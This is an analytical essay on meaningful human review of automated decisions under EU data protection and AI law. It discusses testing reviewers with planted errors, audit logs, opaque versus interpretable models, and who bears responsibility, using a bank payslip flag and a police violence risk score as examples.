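The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, contains self-assessment questions for EU institutions that cover much of this. They include whether the institution measures how many errors reviewers detect and how often they override the system, whether it regularly tests reviewers without the software, and whether it plants anomalies and records how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. For high-stakes decisions, more than one person should check the case independently, and the institution should record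 how often they disagree. Auditors should sample the decision logs at a defined rate, such as 10%, and include both positive and negative outcomes.

A fixed percentage is a poor guide to sample size. Ten percent of 100,000 decisions is 10,000, far more than an auditor needs for a good overall estimate. Ten percent of 200 is only 20, and if all 20 are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 13%.

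The EDPS presents the checklist as a tool for self-assessment, not a formal test of compliance. It names things to measure but sets no pass marks. This leaves room for different kinds of decision, but it also means an institution with a catch rate of 40% can satisfy the checklist item just by having measured that rate.

The checklist also contains a warning that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, its design is deficient. Institutions should not use such a system until they have dealt with the risks. By this standard, an institution cannot defend bad software by pointing to its human reviewers.

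The warning is harder to apply to software that searches for something rare, since most of its flags will be false even if it is accurate. Reviewers dismissed about four fifths of the EU's air passenger hits in 2019, but that was fewer than one dismissal for every 200 passengers. An organisation should therefore decide in advance how many false flags it will tolerate and how many its reviewers can examine properly. It should not make a low override rate the target, since reviewers could meet it by approving more errors.

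### Impact assessments, logs and supervisory authorities

Article 35 of the GDPR requires organisations to assess the risks of certain data processing before they start it, and Article 27 of the LED places a similar duty on the police. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, point out that the GDPR's duty covers important decisions "based on" automated evaluation, not only those based "solely" on it. A company that avoids Article 22 by adding a reviewer therefore still has to do the assessment.

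Lazcoz and de Hert want organisations to use the data protection impact assessment to evaluate human review continually. An organisation can describe a reviewer's authority and competence once, but it needs to check the other conditions of a meaningful review over time. For example, if the assessment reports that caseworkers caught 180 of 200 planted errors in March, it gives evidence that someone can dispute, whereas a statement that "trained caseworkers examine every flag" only describes an intention.

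They also argue that nobody can detect automation bias from a single decision, so it makes little sense to judge case by case whether human involvement was meaningful. They are right about the bias, but a person who challenges a decision needs to know what happened in her case. A team that catches 90% of planted errors may still have approved her file without reading it. The record of her file may settle her claim, while test results can make it more or less plausible.

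Article 25 of the LED requires police systems to log certain operations, including consulting, changing, disclosing and combining personal data. For consultation and disclosure, the log must make it possible to establish the date, time and justification and, as far as possible, who did it. An inspector could find that an officer passed on a facial match eleven seconds after opening it, or never opened the second photograph. But the "justification" is the reason for using the data, not for believing the match. The article doesn't expressly require a record of the software's output, the officer's own view or any override, so a force that wants to test its reviews must record these too.

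Supervisory authorities can inspect such records without waiting for a complaint. Under the LED, they must have access to all the personal data a force is processing and to any information they need for their work. Member states must also give them effective corrective powers, and the directive lists a ban on processing as an example. An authority could re-examine 300 accepted matches itself, so that it relies less on the force's own account. Impact assessments lack this independence because the organisation that wants to use the software writes them.

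### Why compliance is hard to test

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight but doesn't specify how many errors an overseer must catch to be effective. Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test for compliance. An auditor can go through a checklist, which is inexpensive but may reveal little about whether oversight works. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs and intervene correctly, but this takes time and expertise, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after the software or the staff change.

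Some duties also lack a clear right answer. An auditor can plant a wrong income figure, but to plant an "unfair" decision she must first choose among conflicting definitions of fairness. The Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias is hard to test for a different reason. A reviewer may define the term correctly in a quiz and then accept the next wrong output, so the share of planted errors the reviewer catches is better evidence of whether the bias affects their work.

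Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since an organisation can always argue afterwards that it chose the best option available. Standards bodies are working on this. Meanwhile, an organisation can make that argument harder by fixing the test and its target in advance. If it sets a target of catching 90% of planted errors and its reviewers catch 60%, it can't then call the result a success. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's guidance on auditing AI, recommends a written plan that sets out the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerable error. It also recommends logging each override with the reasons.

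Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by running an empirical test where a checklist gives no clear result. For serious decisions, it would be safer to require at least a small empirical test every time, because a checklist can give a clear but wrong result.

### Cost, surveillance and fake cases

Tests take staff away from real cases. At four minutes per file, a team would need about 13 hours to review 200 planted benefit claims. Writing realistic claims and agreeing on the right answers would probably take longer. A national agency can spare the time, but a small company that reviews a few dozen decisions a year cannot, and it would learn little from so few cases anyway. Its supplier or trade association could test reviewers from many companies together, though differences between workplaces would make the result less reliable for each company.

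Ghanem suggests that in very busy operations, a careful audit of a sample may catch more errors than hurried approval of every decision. Nobody has yet run the test Ghanem proposes. Even if Ghanem is right, an organisation can't simply stop reviewing cases outside the sample, because Article 22 would then apply to them.

Employees have reason to dislike tests that record every mistake and every second they spend on a file. Airport screeners can be taken off the X-ray machine because of their test results, and the LED's recitals allow police forces to use logs in internal disciplinary proceedings. Reviewers who fear punishment may concentrate on spotting the fake cases or reject more outputs to be safe.

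An organisation mostly needs results for the whole team to find out whether a review works. It could publish those internally and use individual results only for training, unless someone repeatedly does badly. The drawback is that reviewers differ a lot and some may be unsuited to the job. The EDPS wants failures to lead to an inquiry into their causes, not a search for a scapegoat. If every reviewer misses the same planted error, the likely cause is the software's display or the instructions.

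Planted cases also deceive staff, and they can harm outsiders if they are treated as real outside the test. To guard against this harm, Houston's laboratory entered volunteers' fingerprints under false names in the local database only. It limited these tests to property and other non-violent crimes, since its rules would otherwise have sent the prints to state and federal databases. The EDPS likewise recommends planting anomalies only where this doesn't affect individuals or impair the reviewers' performance. A police force could safely plant a false match in a batch of stored photographs, but a false alert from a live camera might lead officers to stop a real person.

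The agency should tell reviewers that their work will include planted cases, but not which ones. This makes the deception easier to justify and weakens the test only slightly, because a reviewer who can't tell planted cases from real ones has to check them all. Time spent on a planted case delays a real claim, but without such tests the agency would depend on claimants to discover its reviewers' mistakes.

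## Must the reviewer understand the model?

Planted errors can show how many mistakes a reviewer catches, whether or not she understands the software. Some respondents to the Dutch consultation would expect her to fail if the model is opaque, because they think meaningful intervention is impossible where nobody can explain the algorithm. The argument behind this view has three premises and a conclusion:

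1. A review is meaningful only if the reviewer can tell when the output is wrong.
2. She can tell this only if she knows why the model produced it.
3. Nobody can know why an opaque model produced a particular output.
4. So a review of an opaque model's output is not meaningful.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks such a review can be meaningful has to reject at least one premise. The premises are much more convincing in some cases than in others, as two invented examples show.

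A bank uses a neural network, a complex model that learns patterns from examples, to read loan applicants' documents. The network flags a payslip, highlights the employer's registration number, and adds a note that no company in the public register has that number. A bank employee reviews the flag.

In the other example, police software rates a man's risk of committing serious violence at 9 out of 10. His file contains only the score, with no convictions, complaints or witness statements. An officer has to decide whether to put him under surveillance.

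### Does a reviewer have to spot errors?

A reviewer who upholds correct and incorrect flags equally often does no better than a coin toss. If an organisation defends its software by saying that a person will catch the errors, that person must be able to recognise at least some of them.

But reviewers also decide what to do about an output that may well be correct. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) describes an algorithm that predicts which premature babies will develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give a high-risk baby antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could accept the same prediction and would still be making a real decision about the baby.

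The bank employee can spot errors by looking up the registration number. The police officer cannot tell whether the score of 9 is right, but she can sensibly decide that even an accurate 9 doesn't justify watching someone who has done nothing. However, she would have to decide the same for everyone whose file contained only a score, so she would be setting a rule for such files, not reviewing this man's case. Her superiors could have set that rule before they bought the software.

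### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

Cynthia Rudin, an advocate of interpretable models, supports the claim that a reviewer must know why the model produced its output. In the first version of *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) points out that people often have to combine a score with facts the software didn't have. The American risk tool COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current offence, which judges are supposed to add themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes that the score already reflects the seriousness of the offence will leave it out of her own assessment, so it won't be considered at all.

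The objection is that a reviewer can often check an answer without knowing how it was reached. Someone who compares two photographs of a face does this, and so did the call workers in Allegheny County who noticed wrong scores because they had better information about the families. Similarly, the bank employee doesn't know how a neural network reads a payslip, but she can read the number herself and search the register.

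Baum and Laux distinguish a person who forms her own judgment alongside a system from one whose judgment depends on how the system presents the case. Both may have the same power to stop a decision, but only the first provides an independent check. The police officer knows the man only through his score, so she has nothing to compare it with. The premise is therefore false for reviewers with good independent evidence and much more plausible for those without it.

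### Relying on a model because it passed its tests

Some philosophers reject the premise more broadly, arguing that tested performance can justify relying on an output even if nobody can explain it or check it independently.

Those who argue that a reviewer need not understand the model take their best examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they thought this would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. If doctors reject an accurate diagnostic model because it is opaque and use a less accurate one, some patients' health will suffer.

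Durán and Jongsma call their version of this view computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, she can trust the dose of chemotherapy that a program calculates without following the calculation. The evidence for reliability comes from outside the program:

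- developers have compared its results with known solutions and experimental data
- the results don't depend on some arbitrary feature of the model
- similar methods have a record of success
- experts in the field have assessed it.

They also doubt that explanation tools can replace such evidence. If a second program explains the first, the user needs a reason to trust the second, which may be just as opaque. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, note that Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent, because one passage of their paper calls transparency necessary for reliability.

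High accuracy is not enough for a reliabilist. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photos, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions, and reported an accuracy of about 95%. Durán argues that this gave them no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and the network's categories had no connection to any of these. He therefore also requires that a model fit with established knowledge and withstand scrutiny by other experts.

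By this standard, the police could not justify relying on the score of 9 just by reporting that the software did well in a test. They would also have to show that the factors behind the score have a recognised connection to violence. The officer can't establish either point from the man's file. Someone else has to test the software and tell her the results.

Those results can also go out of date as the model's accuracy drifts, or fail to apply elsewhere. Véliz and colleagues imagine a cancer algorithm that leads to unnecessary surgery in a postcode after its toxic factory has closed. Durán mentions that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for cancer treatment, worked well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its results matched or nearly matched local doctors' judgment. A police force would therefore need recent evidence from its own area.

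### What a good record does not justify

Durán and Jongsma accept that a doctor can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it, because she must also consider the risks of treatment and what the patient wants. Véliz and colleagues agree, but think belief and action are harder to separate than this suggests. A program that recommends chemotherapy may contain a hidden judgment about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither doctor nor patient can question a judgment they can't see. A score for the risk of violence may likewise depend on a choice to count arrests that never led to a conviction.

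Average reliability justifies even less when the state uses force against someone. Suppose 100 men have a score of 9 and 80 of them will commit a serious assault. An officer can reasonably believe that any one of them is 80% likely to commit one. But if the police watch all 100, they will watch 20 who would not have done so. Unlike a patient offered a treatment that works for 80% of people, these 20 men cannot refuse.

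The man might ask why the police are watching him, since he has never hurt anyone. The officer could only tell him that the software is right about 80 of every 100 men it flags. She would have to give the same answer to each of the 20 harmless men, so it doesn't address his claim to be one of them.

A breath test for alcohol measures the driver's current state, and in many countries a blood test can confirm or refute the result. No second measurement can check a prediction of what someone will do next year. Police use of breath tests, which neither officers nor suspects understand, is therefore weak support for letting reviewers rely on a predictive model they don't understand, even if it is reliable.

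Another reply is that human judgment is opaque too. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who argue against holding software to a higher standard of transparency than people. Gerards, on Verfassungsblog, similarly doubted that human profiling of air passengers would be more transparent. If the officer had just had a bad feeling about the man, nobody could have inspected that feeling either. But an officer who wants to put someone under surveillance normally has to point to facts that support her suspicion. Applying the same standard to people and software would therefore rule out acting on either the score or the feeling alone.

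The bank doesn't need to rely on its network's record in this way. Its employee can write to the applicant that the register has no company with that number, and the applicant can send the right number or a letter from the employer.

### Does the model have to be opaque?

Durán and Jongsma think that no person or group can follow the calculations of a complex learning algorithm. Levitina (2024) adds in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that reviewers and their employers may be unable to understand how a system works or get information about it. In that case, they can't explain it to the people affected, even when the law requires them to.

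This supports the premise that nobody can know why an opaque model produced an output, but "why" can mean either how the model computed the output or the ground for it. Nobody can trace how the bank's network turned a picture of a payslip into a flag. The employee still knows the ground for the flag, a registration number that isn't in the register, and she needs to check that.

According to Rudin, COMPAS is opaque only because it is a trade secret. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. A court could remove this obstacle by insisting on disclosure in its contract.

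When a model really is too complex to follow, Rudin recommends using a simpler one. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why the simpler model is often nearly as accurate. Whether someone reoffends depends partly on chance and on events that no database records, so even the best model will make many mistakes. In such "noisy" problems, many different models predict about equally well. If there are enough of them, some are likely to be simple, and an organisation can choose one of those.

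Recognising objects in pictures involves much less noise, because whether a given picture contains a chair does not change. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate such tasks.

Simple models also make it easier to find mistakes in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than a simple one. Engineers could read the simple model, and their comments helped her team correct the data. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record. With a scorecard of five factors, the share would be about 5%, and a judge could check all five herself.

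Critics have found cases where simpler models are less accurate. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the best opaque model had a 0.917 probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, compared with 0.900 for a readable model. The paper concludes that an accurate opaque model with explanations can work well. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate than readable ones, though by a limited margin. It also cites public policy research that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but no inherent advantage in explainability for interpretable models either.

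Using readable rules instead of a complex model may add errors mainly in the hardest cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) compared the two for allocating donated kidneys. The rules added almost no errors where the prediction was more certain, and most of the additional errors came from less certain cases. An organisation could use readable rules for the clear cases, but reviewers may want the most help with the less certain ones.

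Rudin has proposed banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the organisation must prove that no such model exists, and predicts that opaque models would then rarely if ever be used for these decisions. This would be difficult to prove, because although computers can now find every good small decision tree for some datasets, nobody can search every possible kind of interpretable model. Rudin's weaker proposal, that organisations report how accurate interpretable methods are, would be easier to enforce and would let outsiders judge whether any gain in accuracy justifies the opaque model.

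Building a good readable model also takes expertise that many organisations lack, and companies make less money from a model that anyone can copy. Rudin replies that when the stakes are high, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model.

Her distinction between noisy and other problems fits the two examples. Complex networks are useful for reading a payslip, and the employee can check the result against the document. Predicting violence is a noisy problem, so a simple scorecard could well match the opaque model. The bank therefore has a better reason than the police to use an opaque model, and its reviewer has less need to understand it.

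Suppose the police switched to a scorecard, and the man's 9 points were three for being male, two for being under 25 and four for his postcode. The officer still couldn't tell whether he would become violent. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a simple model's calculation were no better at catching its large mistakes. But the officer would see that nothing the man had done contributed to his score, and she could ask whether the law allows surveillance on such grounds.

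### Proof before adoption

Ben Green doubts that people can reliably correct even algorithms they understand, so his conclusion is broader than the argument from opacity. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 laws and other policy documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

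Green points out that the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing on the basis that judges could decide how much weight to give them. Allegheny County defended its child protection tool by saying its workers were willing to use their own discretion. If reviewers can't correct a tool's errors, such assurances give people less reason to examine the tool but don't make it safer.

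He proposes that an agency should first justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had a chance to review this justification and a democratic process had approved it. It could not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer.

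Green's proposal would change the incentives in EU law. A police force can currently stay outside Article 11 of the LED by adding an officer whose involvement is meaningful. Under the proposal, it would also need evidence that the officer improves the decisions.

Some reviewers do catch errors, as Allegheny's call workers did. Green mentions this finding but considers it an exception. The finding weakens his general diagnosis more than his remedy, because the county could have submitted it as evidence.

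More seriously, prior approval concerns how a system performs on average. It can't correct a misplaced comma on a form filled in a year later, so agencies would still need people to deal with individual cases. Democratic approval might also give little protection to a small group that the software often flags, because most voters would not belong to it. An agency that wants to buy a system also has a reason to present the evidence favourably, so someone independent would have to check it.

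Lazcoz and de Hert's position is between Green's and that of the current law. They would keep the human reviewer but argue that "human intervention will not work without human governance". Levitina wants organisations to assess reviewers' competence, knowledge and even moral character, and to tell people how the software and the reviewer each contributed to a decision. Organisations can test competence, but a test of moral character could easily introduce the assessor's own prejudices.

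The bank could meet a standard like Green's fairly easily. It could deliberately flag some genuine payslips and count how often employees cleared them after checking the register. The police could test how well the score predicts violence, but they would struggle to show that officers improve on the score when the file contains nothing else. Under Green's proposal, they could not use the officer's review to justify the software.

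### Someone to answer for the decision

Some people want a human to decide even if she makes no fewer mistakes than the software. In the European Commission's preparatory work for the 1995 data protection directive, Lazcoz and de Hert find two reasons for human intervention that don't depend on accuracy. People should be able to contest decisions about them, and organisations should remain responsible for the decisions they make. Lazcoz and de Hert refer to Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Joseph K. and won't reason with him.

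The argument from dignity is that an organisation owes a person reasons and a hearing, because he is not just an object to be sorted. If this is right, the first premise is too narrow, since a review could also be meaningful if someone listened and took responsibility.

But accuracy still matters. Being watched by the police for no good reason is also an indignity, and an innocent man might prefer accurate software to a polite officer who is wrong more often. If the officer listens to him and then just repeats that his score is 9, he is hardly better off than Joseph K. He could tell her that he has a steady job and has never been in a fight, but she wouldn't know whether the score already reflected this. The bank employee can give an applicant a real hearing because a letter from his employer could change her mind.

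Durán and Jongsma argue that people can be responsible for using tools they don't fully understand, as doctors are when they use MRI scanners. This seems right where the user knows how well the tool works and can interpret its results. The bank employee can answer for her decision on the payslip in this sense. The officer could explain why she used the score, but not why this man deserved it.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give a more general account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. They propose two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the tracking condition, the whole system, including the people in it, must respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must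 understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

On this account, having a person approve each decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. The bank's process tracks the relevant facts, because the employee will clear the payslip if the company turns out to exist. She also understands enough about the flag to take responsibility for what she does with it.

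The police's process fails the tracking condition if nothing the man does or says can change the outcome. It might still satisfy the tracing condition through a chief constable who knows the software's error rates and accepts responsibility for using it, even if the officer understands nothing about the model. Both conditions come in degrees, and a weakness of the account is that it doesn't specify how many reasons a system must respond to or how much a responsible person must understand.

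### Blame without control

Holding a reviewer responsible can be unfair if she has little influence on the outcome. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

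One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control of the plane. They received much of the blame, although automation had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand and they had to take over at a very difficult moment.

Reviewers can end up in the same position. Green warns that oversight policies let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to low-level staff, and Rudin points out that the companies that profit from opaque models are not necessarily responsible for the quality of individual predictions. The officer has no way of telling whether the man will attack someone. If she ignores the score and he does, an inquiry may ask why she dismissed a 9. If she orders surveillance and he turns out to be harmless, the records will show that she made the decision.

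We could fairly hold the bank employee responsible if she rejected the payslip without searching the register, because she could have checked it. If her orders leave her the choice, the officer is responsible for whether she treats a bare score as sufficient. Responsibility for the score itself belongs to the people who built the software, tested it and decided that officers should use it on someone with an otherwise empty file.
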